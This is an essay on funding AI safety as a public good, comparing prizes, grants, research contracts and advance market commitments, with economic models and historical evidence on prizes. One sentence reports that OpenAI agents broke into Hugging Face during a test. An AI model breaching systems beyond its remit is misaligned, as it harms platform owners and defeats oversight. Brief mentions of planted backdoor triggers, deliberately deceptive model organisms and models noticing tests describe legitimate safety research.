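# Prizes, grants and procurement as ways to fund AI safety public goods

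## What does it mean to pay for AI safety as a public good?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause large accidents or to help people do serious harm. Companies, universities, charities and governments all do some of it, and much of what they produce is knowledge, such as a training technique, a test or a finding about how a model fails. Economists call a good "public" when many people can use it at once and its producer cannot easily charge them for it. A published safety method nearly fits this definition. Markets undersupply such goods, so governments and philanthropists have to decide how much more to pay for and how. They can give grants, offer prizes or sign research contracts. They can also promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, an arrangement called an advance market commitment (AMC).

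### Why companies produce too little

The economist Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, traces the problem to two properties of ideas. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that a thousand firms can use the same idea at once, whereas an hour of an engineer's labour can go to only one firm. They are also often non-excludable, because competitors can copy a product or take it apart once it is on sale. Suppose a laboratory spends two years finding a way to tell when a chatbot is deceiving its user, and then publishes the method. Every competitor can adopt it the following week. The laboratory has paid the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, and managers who expect this may never start the research.

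Patents are the usual remedy. They let an inventor exclude imitators for a fixed period, but they also keep the invention from some people who would have gained from it. That makes them an awkward fit for a safeguard, which does the most good when everybody has it. Some knowledge is also hard to cover with patents. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003), a study of other ways to pay for research, gives the example of the double helix. Even if someone could have patented the fact that DNA has that shape, collecting a royalty on every use of it would have been hard. A theory of why AI systems deceive people would be the same kind of knowledge.

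Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole countries in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A government or company can contribute less and rely on safety work that others fund. When enough of them do this, less safety work gets done than they would all have wanted.

A second market failure is that many of the harms fall on people who neither make nor buy the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that lets people create intimate images of others without their consent. The harm falls on the victims and has little effect on the developer's finances. The developer's incentive to prevent harm is even weaker when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

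Research money does much more to make safeguards available than to get developers to adopt them. A free safety method still costs something to use, and a company that does not pay for the harm it would prevent may decline to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

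The public-good label also fits some safety work better than the rest. Blomquist and colleagues note that the inputs (computing power, money, skilled people) are rival and excludable. For example, when one company hires a researcher, that person is unavailable to other teams. Some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep it to themselves. Some also loses its value when published, since a full account of how a developer blocks attacks on its model can help attackers.

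### What developers pay for anyway

Frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, still do a lot of safety work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that ordinary business motives should give a company enough reason to avoid failures if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years and those customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Insults from a chatbot, for example, are easy to notice and quickly embarrass the company that made it.

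In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify which safety research companies have their own incentives to do. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into research areas, then asked whether each area would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. The largest group, 31 papers, concerned better ways of training models on human feedback. The best-known of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model toward answers that human raters prefer. RLHF began as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more pleasant to use, which gave developers a commercial reason to refine it.

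At the other end were three areas that Delaney and colleagues expected to progress slowly without outside money:

- Safety by design, the search for kinds of AI system that are safe by construction, had two papers. It offers little to the next product.
- "Model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive in order to study them, had one. A company that publishes such work may alarm the public, invite regulation and, if something later goes wrong, look as though it knew.
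- Multi-agent safety, about harms that arise when AI systems interact, had none, and in that area it is hard to say whose fault a failure is.

The count covers only published papers, and the search missed some relevant work at DeepMind, so the zero overstates the neglect.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, instead distinguishes between types of research. Companies will refine techniques they already have, but exploratory work has a large up-front cost and some of its benefits go to rivals, so there is reason to suspect a shortage of it. Trout works for an AI insurer and favours compulsory insurance as part of the answer, but also regards public grants as essential.

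*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a different gap in 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes issues in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial settings. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, which are surely part of the reason. But the share was only 6% at the universities, which have no product to protect but lack the companies' data on how people use these systems.

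The boundary also moves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post written afterwards, argues that such incidents have raised the commercial value of safety, so charitable money for work resembling a laboratory's own now buys less than it did. The post exempts ambitious long shots at alignment and research on verifying treaties. Its argument rests on a simplified model and no data, but it is a fair warning against assuming that topics neglected in 2024 are still neglected in 2026. Funders want additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without their funding.

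### Five things a funder might buy

Nobody can write a cheque for "safety" in general. Five more specific purchases cover much of the range.

1. A new theory of alignment would explain how to make an advanced system pursue the aims its developers intend, with reasons to expect this to hold in situations nobody has tested. Once published it is almost a pure public good. It is also very hard to order. Oscar Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, doubts that anyone can specify a solution in enough detail to write the rules of a technical prize.

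2. An interpretability method turns the numbers inside a model into concepts a person can follow, so that researchers might, for instance, look for signs of deception. Developers have some reason to pay for this themselves, because engineers improve what they understand. Some results are easy to check: the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the secret trigger they had planted in an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

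3. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what a model can do or how safely it behaves. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats it as a public good in the strict sense once it serves as a public standard, since regulators, corporate buyers and rival researchers all benefit from a test that one organisation paid for. Benchmarks wear out, too. As models improve, somebody has to write harder questions, and the cost of a useful test goes up.

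4. An independent audit is an examination of a particular model or company by people whom the company does not control. If the findings stay confidential, the client gets most of the benefit; if they come out, everyone does. Here the source of the money matters as much as the amount. Delaney and colleagues point out that outside evaluators who depend on developers for business have a motive to set easy tests.

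5. A hardware device could verify how chips are used, for example by showing that a data centre is running finished models and not training new ones. The device is an ordinary private good, since a unit in one building cannot also sit in another. The public part is the confidence it gives rival companies or governments that the other side is keeping an agreement. Delaney thinks this the most promising area for prizes, because engineers can say in technical detail what they need.

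### Paying before and paying after

*Push or Pull?* (Rietzke, 2015) defines push funding as subsidies for research inputs and pull funding as rewards for research output. The US government has traditionally relied on push funding, paying for most of its research through grants and contracts, according to the Center for Global Development's *Enabling US Government Participation in Pull Mechanisms for Social Impact Innovation*. Pull funding shifts the cost of failed research from the funder to the researcher.

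A grant is money paid up front for a project that the researcher proposes, so the funder bears the risk. Maurer and Scotchmer observe that a grantmaker cannot ensure that a proposal is feasible or recover the money if the project misses its objective. But grants let people attempt projects they could never have financed themselves. Some funders provide in-kind funding, such as computing time or model access, instead of cash.

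An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The sponsor pays only at the end, and losing competitors never recover their costs, so the purse, the total money on offer, has to be large compared with the cost of a single attempt. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of drug development, where the industry's trade body estimated that fewer than one effort in five succeeds. If only successes earn a reward, the reward must be at least five times the average cost of an effort. Competitors also have to trust the sponsor to pay. It helps if the result is verifiable, meaning that a judge or court can check it well enough for payment to depend on it. If it isn't, a sponsor can commit to giving the purse to the best entry whatever its quality, as the organisers of air races did before the Second World War. This stops the sponsor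 from backing out, but the sponsor may have to pay for an entry of little value.

Under a research contract, the funder chooses a supplier and agrees on the work, often in stages, with a milestone payment when the supplier shows an intermediate result. The two sides share the risk because the supplier may have to finance one stage at a time and the funder can stop after a bad one. Contracts usually count as push funding, though milestone payments add some pull. The first stage may do little more than collect ideas. The US Air Force began its F-22 fighter programme in 1981 by asking industry for suggestions, wrote detailed specifications based on the best ones, and did not select two companies to continue until 1986.

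An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a future product that meets a set standard. In Williams's example, sponsors might guarantee a top-up of $15 per treatment, up to a maximum number of treatments, for any vaccine that meets the specification and that poor countries choose to buy at $1. In return, the maker accepts a cap on the later price or licenses the technology to others. The developer bears the risk that the science fails or that nobody wants the product. The sponsor pays for use because it pays with each sale, whereas many prizes pay for a demonstration.

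Late payment appeals to sponsors because they pay nothing if nothing is produced. It is hard to fit into an annual budget, however, and the Center for Global Development's *Case for More Pull Financing* lists uncertainty about when, and whether, payment will fall due among the reasons that governments avoid it. Delaney sees a further advantage for donors whose investments are growing fast, who could more than double their money by paying later. A commenter on the essay objected that a competitor with equally good investments will discount a distant prize by the same factor, so the donor gains nothing. The objection seems right for such competitors, but few research groups have a donor's investment returns, and many could not wait for the money at all. One way to address this is to combine late payment with upfront funding. Chris Snyder, an economist who helped to design the vaccine commitment,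 similarly argues in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* that pull funding should supplement push funding, not replace it.

### Targeted and blue-sky prizes

Maurer and Scotchmer divide prizes according to who thinks of the problem. In a targeted prize, the sponsor names a need and sets a performance standard before anyone starts. Britain's 1714 reward for a way to find longitude at sea is a famous example. The French prize of 1795 for preserving food for the army and navy is closer to buying a public good. Nicolas Appert won it in 1810 by heating food in sealed bottles, and the sponsors paid him on condition that he publish the technique.

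In a blue-sky prize, nobody states the need beforehand, and the judges are expected to recognise merit. The Nobel Prizes work this way and pay the same whatever the discovery is worth. Lyon's silk industry had a better system, in which weavers who had improved the craft could petition a committee for a reward. The committee set the amount using measures such as how many other weavers had adopted the improvement.

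The split largely matches the one that AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) draws between inducement prizes and recognition prizes, which reward past achievement. Lyon fits less neatly, because a weaver who knew that the committee existed had a reason to experiment even though it had asked for nothing in particular. In AI safety, a reward for a working chip-verification device would be targeted, and an annual award for the best alignment paper would be blue-sky. Delaney suggests a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", payable when a diverse panel of researchers agrees that someone has done it. This falls somewhere between the two, because it has a named goal but no written standard for judging whether someone has met it.

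### The setting in 2026

Funders of AI safety now work alongside a rich and concentrated industry. The Singapore AI Safety Institute estimates that revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year, and expects AI investment in 2026 to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. A few companies hold the strongest models and also lead in safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any university in the comparison. Researchers who don't work for a frontier developer can freely download only open-weight models, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the strongest models. A new group of philanthropists with AI fortunes, including some employees of the frontier developers, is preparing to give.

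## When does economic theory favour a prize, a grant or a contract?

If a funder knew what every safety project would cost and what its result would be worth, it could simply pick the projects with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) start from this case in *Intellectual Property*. Funders usually know less than the researchers do, and most of the theory concerns how they should fund research when they do.

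### What the funder knows

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer credit it as the first formal treatment of how unequal information should affect the choice among them. In Wright's model, the researchers all see the same opportunity and only the funder is uninformed, so the best method depends on what the funder doesn't know.

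A funder who offers a prize needs to know roughly what a solution is worth but not what the research will cost, since teams that cannot do the work for the prize money will stay away. A funder who signs contracts decides how many teams work and how much each one spends. This requires good estimates of the costs and the odds of success, but it lets the funder prevent teams from duplicating experiments. Patents require the least knowledge because the market sets the reward, but users then pay for the research through higher prices.

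The best choice also depends on how many teams can do the research. If only one can, Gallini and Scotchmer recommend a prize equal to the research's full social value, because the team then weighs costs and benefits as society would. If several can and the funder only has to find the cheapest, an auction for the contract is enough. A funder who has to find the best team and also make it work fast needs to combine a contract with a prize. In one scheme Gallini and Scotchmer describe, teams choose from a menu of fixed fees and prizes, and the funder can tell from their choices how efficient they are.

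Prizes and simple auctions also fail to pool what different teams know. Suppose one firm has low costs but doubts that a project is worth much, while another has high costs but good reason to think the project is valuable. If they shared what they knew, the first firm would go ahead. As competitors, they may both stay out. A grantmaker who reads proposals from both might notice that the project is worth doing and that the first firm could do it for less.

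Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, also consider who should bear the risk. They favour prizes when the buyer can state its need, does not know which technology will meet it, and has to guarantee the first successful inventor a minimum return. The guarantee protects an inventor whose product works but would not have sold, but not a team whose research fails. Brennan et al. think the buyer should pay a larger share of the research cost in advance when the research is riskier.

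### Ideas, values and costs

Maurer and Scotchmer describe an idea with two numbers, its value to society per year (v) and the cost of turning it into an innovation (c). If the benefits last forever and the interest rate is r, their total value today is v/r. For example, at an interest rate of 5%, a safeguard that prevents $500,000 of harm a year is worth $10 million today, so it is worth developing if it costs less than that to develop.

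A patent holder collects only part of this value, for a limited time. A prize equal to what the patent would have earned gives the inventor the same reason to do the work and spares users the higher price, provided that the sponsor then releases the invention to everyone, which sponsors often don't do. Of the 21 prizes whose intellectual property terms Brennan and colleagues list, 14 required the winner to license the work to the organiser, four required the winner to hand over the rights, and three required neither. A licence for the organiser does not make a safety method public, so the rules of a prize for a public good must also require publication.

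Maurer and Scotchmer give three reasons why paying researchers whatever they spent works badly. The relevant cost is the least the result could have cost, but a researcher's accounts show only what the researcher spent, including any waste. Laboratories also share staff and equipment among many projects, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total spending belongs to each project. Most importantly, some research fails, so payments for the successes have to cover the failures too, as in drug development.

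Targeted prizes are meant for known needs, and blue-sky prizes for scarce ideas. Several people can usually think of ways to meet a known need, whereas a scarce idea has occurred to only one person. Duplicated effort is therefore a serious worry with known needs but much less of one with scarce ideas. In 2002 Google offered a prize for a program that did something interesting with its library of web pages. The winner combined Google's data with census addresses so that people could search by area. Any competent programmer could have written the code once somebody had the idea. In AI safety, noticing a type of failure that nobody was looking for is a similar achievement.

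### Paying for something a court can check

If a result's importance is not verifiable, meaning that nobody could prove it in court, the sponsor can refuse to pay even when every expert in the field agrees that the result is important. Researchers who foresee this will not start the work.

Sponsors therefore use stand-ins for value. A $30 million prize announced in 1992 for an efficient refrigerator required the winner to sell 250,000 units by 1997. Whirlpool won but sold only 200,000, so the sponsors did not pay. The security company RSA offered $250,000 to the first team to factor a particular 2048-bit number, which would have shown that RSA's encryption was weaker than the company hoped. Anyone could have checked a claim by multiplying the factors.

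If no stand-in is good enough, a sponsor can still promise the prize money to the best entry, as the air races did. Maurer and Scotchmer also describe a prototype contest, based on work by Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale. Each firm agrees on a price with the sponsor before starting work, and the sponsor later buys the prototype it prefers at the agreed price. A court only has to enforce the price. A firm that asks too much risks losing to a cheaper competitor, which keeps prices down.

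The drawback is waste. In the simplest case, two firms have equally good ideas, and each is sure to succeed if it invests. If the innovation is worth $10 million and costs $1 million to develop, each firm has a 10% chance of not investing. There is then a 1% chance that neither invests and the sponsor gets nothing, and an 81% chance that both pay to develop the innovation when the sponsor needs only one of them to do so.

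### Eight teams where four would do

An ordinary prize can waste money in the same way. Suppose a solution to some safety problem is worth $10 million to society (V). Each team that tries spends $1 million and succeeds with probability 0.2 (p), independently of the others. A sponsor offers a purse (P) of $10 million, and if several teams succeed, a lottery picks the winner.

With n teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Since the teams are alike, each can expect to win P(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/n. Teams enter as long as this covers their $1 million cost. With eight teams, each can expect $1.04 million. A ninth would lower that to $0.96 million, so only eight enter.

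The socially best number of teams is smaller, at four. Another team helps only if it succeeds and all the others fail, so the nth team adds an expected V·p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The fourth team adds $1.02 million, slightly more than it spends, while the fifth would add only $0.82 million, less than it would spend.

| Teams | Chance of a solution | Expected pay per team | Value added by the last team | Net value to society |
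|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $2.00m | $2.00m | $1.00m |
| 4 | 59% | $1.48m | $1.02m | $1.90m |
| 5 | 67% | $1.34m | $0.82m | $1.72m |
| 8 | 83% | $1.04m | $0.42m | $0.32m |
| 9 | 87% | $0.96m | $0.34m | −$0.34m |

Going from four teams to eight raises the chance of a solution from 59% to 83%. That gain is worth about $2.4 million, but the extra teams spend $4 million, so net value falls from about $1.9 million to $0.3 million. Too many teams can enter because, as Maurer and Scotchmer set out for patents, teams compare their cost with the average reward, while society should compare it with what one more team adds. Part of what a new entrant expects to win is money that another team would have won anyway.

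The sponsor can correct this with a smaller purse. A purse between about $6.8 million and $7.4 million attracts exactly four teams, but a $5.5 million purse attracts only one. Below $5 million nobody enters, because a team that succeeds one time in five needs a purse of at least five times its cost. The sponsor has to know the teams' costs and chances of success to choose the right purse, although a prize is supposed to make that information unnecessary.

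A sponsor who does know them could sign contracts with four teams at $1 million each. On average this costs the same as offering a $6.8 million prize, which the sponsor has a 59% chance of paying, but the prize shifts the risk to the teams. If eight teams compete for $10 million, each has about a 10% chance of winning and otherwise loses $1 million, for an average profit of $40,000. A large company can take many such bets, but a university group or a small nonprofit usually can't afford one.

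Contracts have a further advantage if the funder can wait, because it could hire the eight teams one after another and stop at the first success. The chance of a solution would still be 83%, but expected spending would fall from $8 million to about $4.2 million, leaving a net value of $4.2 million. However, the work could take eight times as long, which is a serious drawback if the solution has to arrive before the next generation of models.

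Prize organisers, by contrast, count the entrants' spending as a benefit. Challenge Works (2026), which runs such contests, says that prizes often draw in outside capital worth several times the purse. That is a fair point if the money would otherwise have gone to something less useful. In the race to fly non-stop from New York to Paris, which Charles Lindbergh won in 1927, the teams spent $400,000 between them, and Lindbergh's flight cost $25,000. Someone other than the sponsor paid for the other attempts. For a philanthropist who wants more AI safety work in total, it matters whether the entrants' money would otherwise have gone to a company's marketing or to other safety research.

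### Limiting the field

An open prize also leaves it to chance which teams take part. In Maurer and Scotchmer's example, a $100 prize has two possible contestants, with costs of $70 and $60. If both entered, each could expect to win only $50, less than either's costs, so just one enters, and it may well be the one with the higher costs.

When courts cannot verify research results and the sponsor cannot observe effort, the sponsor can hold a research tournament, which pays a fixed prize for the best result by a deadline. Curtis Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) studies tournaments in which firms pay for repeated attempts and submit their best one. It finds that free entry is generally a mistake, because each firm in a large field has a small chance of winning, so it gains little from an extra month of work and stops early. A sponsor does better with fewer contestants, and can charge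 them an entry fee to recover some of what they expect to gain.

Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee showed in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999) that for a large class of contests the best number of contestants is two. The sponsor then has to find the right two, and they showed that ordinary entry fees and auctions can select the wrong firms. They designed an auction in which the strongest firms bid the most for a place.

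In the example above, however, four teams are better than two. The results differ because Fullerton and McAfee looked for the cheapest way to obtain a given amount of effort, whereas the example assumes that each team adds a separate chance of success. So a small field suits a task that everyone would approach in much the same way, such as making an existing detector faster, and a larger field is better when nobody knows which approach will work. A sponsor who restricts entry also has to judge the teams beforehand, and so loses the chance that an unknown competitor will win, which is one attraction of an open prize.

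### What competitors keep to themselves

During a research project, teams learn things that would help the others, and if one approach starts to look promising, people and money should move toward it. Teams competing for a single prize have little reason to share their findings or support such a shift. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that each team would like the others to drop out, so it may hide a setback or exaggerate its progress. The others know this and discount what it tells them.

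Their contrasting case is nuclear fusion, which governments have funded for decades. Researchers knew almost all of the twenty or so approaches by 1952. When a Soviet design, the tokamak, outperformed the others in trials in the 1960s, other countries changed direction, and by 1972 they had finished or begun at least seventeen tokamaks. The case shows that researchers acted on one another's evidence, which private competitors might have suppressed. It does not show that they chose well, because no approach had produced a working power source when the paper was written.

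Secrecy is especially harmful in AI safety because so many useful findings are negative. If a promising way of detecting deception stops working on larger models, every other team using it needs to know. But a prize contestant who discovers this gains by keeping quiet while rivals continue to use the method. Grants and contracts can require publication at each stage. A prize can do so only if the sponsor splits the purse and pays for intermediate results, which makes it more like a contract with milestones.

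### Paying with the next contract

A sponsor can offer a prize other than cash, such as a contract. After large cost overruns in the 1960s, the US Air Force began paying two companies to build prototypes and fly them against each other, which led to the F-16 and F-18 fighters. The winner's main reward was the contract to build the aircraft.

Che, Iossa and Rey (2021), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study when a buyer should reward innovation with a prize and when with a contract. In their model, a firm puts effort into an innovation, but the buyer cannot see how much. The buyer then sees how valuable the innovation is and chooses one of several firms, including the innovator, to put it into use.

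Suppliers know their own costs better than the buyer does, so the buyer has to leave the winner some profit. Otherwise a cheap supplier would have no reason to reveal its low costs. That profit can also reward research if the buyer favours the innovator when choosing the winner. Favouring the innovator slightly costs the buyer very little, because it changes the outcome only when the buyer was almost indifferent between two suppliers, yet it gives the innovator a real reason to try harder. If the buyer knew every supplier's costs, the conventional advice to give the job to the cheapest supplier and reward the innovator in cash would be right.

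The best scheme in the model sets two thresholds for the value of an innovation. Below the lower threshold, the buyer puts the innovator at a disadvantage in the competition for the follow-on contract, because favouring the innovator would reward a lack of effort. Between the two thresholds, the innovator has an advantage in that competition but receives no cash. Above the higher threshold, it has the advantage and also receives a cash prize, though in some cases no innovation is valuable enough to qualify. When several firms innovate, the buyer gives any cash prize to only one of them.

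The scheme assumes that a contract can depend on the value of the innovation. Che and colleagues also consider a buyer who can see the value but cannot write it into a contract. That buyer should promise the innovator a fixed advantage whenever the project goes ahead. The buyer will proceed only if the innovation is worth its price, so the decision to proceed takes the place of a judge's assessment of its value. South Korea does something similar with infrastructure projects that companies propose without being asked. The proposer gets a bonus in the later tender worth 5% of the total score, or 10% if the authority adopts the plan without changes.

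Some safety work fits this arrangement. A government could pay for prototypes of a device that monitors AI chips, then favour the designer of the best one when it orders thousands of the devices. A group that invents a better audit could win the contract to carry out audits. But a theorist who explains how to align advanced systems has nothing to manufacture, and only the developer of a frontier model can install an outside team's safeguard inside it. Che and colleagues recommend keeping research and implementation separate when innovators are poor at implementing, as is the case for much of the work outside teams produce.

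### How grants can work at all

In theory, a grant looks like the worst of these methods because nobody can enforce the researcher's promise. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) note in *Designing Scientific Grants* that economists have studied grants less than prizes and patents.

Maurer and Scotchmer attribute the success of grants to repetition, because a researcher who takes the money and does nothing will not get another grant. Suppose a project costs c, the grant is ρ, the researcher has λ good ideas a year, and the interest rate is r. A researcher who cheats saves c today but loses the profit on all future grants, so the researcher does the work if c ≤ (λ/r)(ρ − c). If projects cost $100,000, grants pay $120,000 and the interest rate is 10%, this holds for anyone with at least one good idea every two years. People with fewer ideas gain more by cheating once, and then lose their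 funding. Repeated grants therefore select productive researchers even though the funder cannot measure how productive they are. Larger grants also give less productive people a reason to do the work. At $150,000, one good idea every five years is enough.

The argument depends on researchers expecting future grants. If there is a 30% chance each year that the grant programme will close or the field will change beyond recognition, a researcher discounts future grants at about 40% instead of 10%, and the $120,000 grant is enough to keep only those with two good ideas a year honest. Many people in AI safety expect changes of that kind. But many of them also chose the field because they care about the result, and the model leaves that motive out. The model also treats every failure as cheating. Honest projects often fail in exploratory research, so a funder has to judge researchers on their whole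 record rather than cut them off after one failure.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI safety

Almost every result above depends on somebody being able to verify, or at least recognise, the value of the work, and for much of AI safety nobody can. A method for keeping advanced systems honest is valuable if it works on models that do not exist yet, including models that can notice they are being tested. Judges can test it on today's models, but the result is only a weak proxy for that value. Failures are easier to verify than successes. A contestant who gets past a safeguard can show the judges how, just as a contestant in RSA's challenge could produce the factors, but no demonstration proves that a safeguard cannot be bypassed. If the sponsor pays for performance on a proxy, researchers will work on that and neglect whatever the judges cannot measure, which economists call the multitask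 problem.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed using auctions to estimate an invention's value to society. The government takes over a patent and auctions it to competing firms, but nearly always releases the invention to the public instead of completing the sale. Because the sale has a small chance of going through, firms bid what the patent is worth to them, and the government scales up the winning bid to get its estimate. This might work for a drug, but a safety method mostly protects people who are not the developer's customers, so developers' bids would reveal little about its value to society.

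A sponsor can avoid relying on courts to judge quality by committing to pay for the best entry or by favouring the innovator in a later contract, but it must still be able to recognise a good result. Where even experts disagree about which results are good, the sponsor has no basis for paying for results and has to judge people and plans instead, as grantmakers do.

The chance of success is also unclear. A drug company can estimate its chances from a long history of successes and failures, but a team working on a new theory of alignment has no comparable record. If the team's chance of success is 2% instead of 20%, the smallest prize that would justify a $1 million attempt rises from $5 million to $50 million, even with no competitors. A sponsor who overestimates the chance will offer too little to attract any entrants, and one who underestimates it will offer more than necessary and attract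 too many.

The attempts are not always independent either. Teams that read the same papers and study the same open-weight models may all rely on the same assumption. In the extreme case where all the teams in the example succeed or fail together, a $10 million prize still attracts two teams, but the second does not raise the chance of success. The example also treats the teams as identical, although a frontier developer with its own models and computing power has different costs and a different chance of success from an outside team.

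Finally, the solution in the example is worth $10 million only if people use it, but a prize, unlike an advance market commitment, normally pays for a demonstration. If there is only a 50% chance that developers will adopt the winning method, it is worth $5 million on average, and even a single $1 million attempt with a 20% chance of success would only break even.

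## Do prizes bring about work that would not have happened anyway?

A real sponsor can't assume that every team starts work because of the prize, as all eight teams do in the example. Some teams may already have been working on the problem, and others may have dropped an equally useful project to enter. To measure additionality, the sponsor would have to compare the world with the prize to an otherwise identical world without it, which nobody can observe.

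Williams uses the Archon X Prize for Genomics to illustrate the difficulty of answering this question. The prize offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes in ten days at less than $10,000 each. Several firms were investing in faster sequencing before the prize existed, and the sponsors may have picked the goal for the same reasons that had attracted the firms. A winning entry would therefore have been little evidence that the prize caused the advance. Even if the technology was coming anyway, the prize might have sped it up or improved it, but testing that would require knowing when the technology would have arrived without the prize and how good it would have been.

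Counting winners also can't show whether prizes bring about new work. The consultancy McKinsey compiled a list of about 200 inducement prizes in 2009, and sponsors had awarded all but a handful. This could be because prizes work well or because sponsors choose goals that somebody is about to reach. To tell which, researchers need a comparison group, such as similar technologies that had no prize or similar people who had no chance to win one.

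### A century of farm machinery

The best evidence on inducement prizes comes from English agriculture. From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year, and it usually announced a year ahead which kinds of machine would compete for money and medals. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) combines records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards up to 1939 with data on more than 900,000 British patents. It sorts the machines into twelve categories and tests whether a category attracted more entries and patents when it had more prizes.

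A rotation fixed in 1855 gave each of three groups of machines its turn for prizes every third year. Between 1856 and 1872, the society therefore had little chance to choose groups because inventors were already busy with them. Extra patents in a group's prize year are evidence that the prizes caused the increase, unless invention in that group followed the same three-year cycle for some other reason.

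| Outcome | Doubling the prize money | One more medal of any kind | One more gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries, 1839–1939 | +7% | +12% | +53% |
| Patents, 1839–1939 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Patents, 1856–1872 | Less than +1% | +8% | +12% to +16% |

The effects were larger for patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a rough sign of value. In the rotation years, an extra medal was associated with 18% more of these patents, and an extra gold medal with 23% more. Williams, using a version of the paper then in press, gives the medal figure as 20 to 21% and the effect of doubling the money as 4%.

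Brunt and colleagues trust the rotation years most, and that design is cleaner. But if the society had favoured busy categories in the other years, the estimate for the whole century should have been too high, but it is indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that prizes may have carried less information once news travelled faster, and that the rotation gave inventors more time to prepare. Either explanation could be true. Still, the evidence that prizes produced inventions, and not just entries, comes from 17 years. The gold medal estimates are less reliable still, because the society announced only 16 in the whole century and several of the estimates weaken once the analysis accounts for the cash on offer.

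A prize may move inventors from one problem to another, such as from ploughs to reapers, without increasing the total amount of invention. Brunt and colleagues followed people who repeatedly entered agricultural competitions or took out patents, and found no sign that prizes made them switch categories. More surprisingly, a gold medal was associated with 36% more renewed patents among agricultural inventors who never entered, perhaps because the prize list showed them which problems mattered. But the test for switching covers only kinds of farm machinery, so it would miss an engineer who would otherwise have improved looms. The study also can't rule out that inventors held back finished machines until their category was eligible for a prize, or that the contests led them to patent machines they would have built anyway. However, fewer than one in five entries had a patent, so the patent count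 misses many inventions that the prizes may have encouraged.

Prestige that helped sell machines was probably a bigger attraction than the cash. On average, the cash covered about a third of the price of one machine of the winning kind. Offering more prizes drew more entrants, but offering bigger ones did not. Winners could advertise the society's "mark of approval" to farmers, and the typical show drew about 100,000 visitors. A team that gives away a safety method has nothing to sell, so a medal would have to help it in some other way, such as by leading to a job offer or making the next grant easier to get.

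### Publicity after the award

Recognition prizes set no goal, but they may still attract people to a subject. Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, studied the awards at London's Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851. After the exhibition, US patenting rose 40% more for the prize-winners than for other exhibits. The gap remained when Moser and Nicholas allowed for earlier trends in each technology, which they needed to do because the judges were picking good technologies that might have flourished without a medal. They also looked at technologies described on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded from the comparison that publicity may be an important part of how such prizes work. If so, a funder could get some of the benefit by drawing attention to a promising line of research without holding a contest.

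Tom Nicholas found something similar in Japan, where organisers had awarded 1.2 million prizes by 1911, most of which carried no money. Williams reports that patents increased by about 30%. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) add that patents increased only in the less technologically developed parts of the country and that the estimates are imprecise.

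The same review relies most on a study by Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi of 405 scientific prizes between 1970 and 2007. In the five to ten years after an award, the winning topic had 40% more publications and 37% more new researchers than comparable topics. But those researchers might otherwise have worked on other topics. Another study in the review found that scientists working on subjects close to a prizewinner's lost citations, and that the extra attention to the winner made up for this loss only in fields that had previously received little attention. This suggests that a prize for neglected safety research is more likely to increase the total amount of research than one for an already fashionable subject.

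### Experiments with volunteers

Randomised trials avoid most of these difficulties because chance decides who gets which reward. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran one on TopCoder, a company that hosts programming contests. More than 500 programmers spent ten days on an algorithm for NASA, some competing for $1,000 and others for no cash. According to Williams, the money nearly doubled performance, and the effect was greatest among the most skilled. But every group had a contest to enter, so the trial measured only the effect of adding cash and can't show whether the contest itself brought about work that would not have happened anyway.

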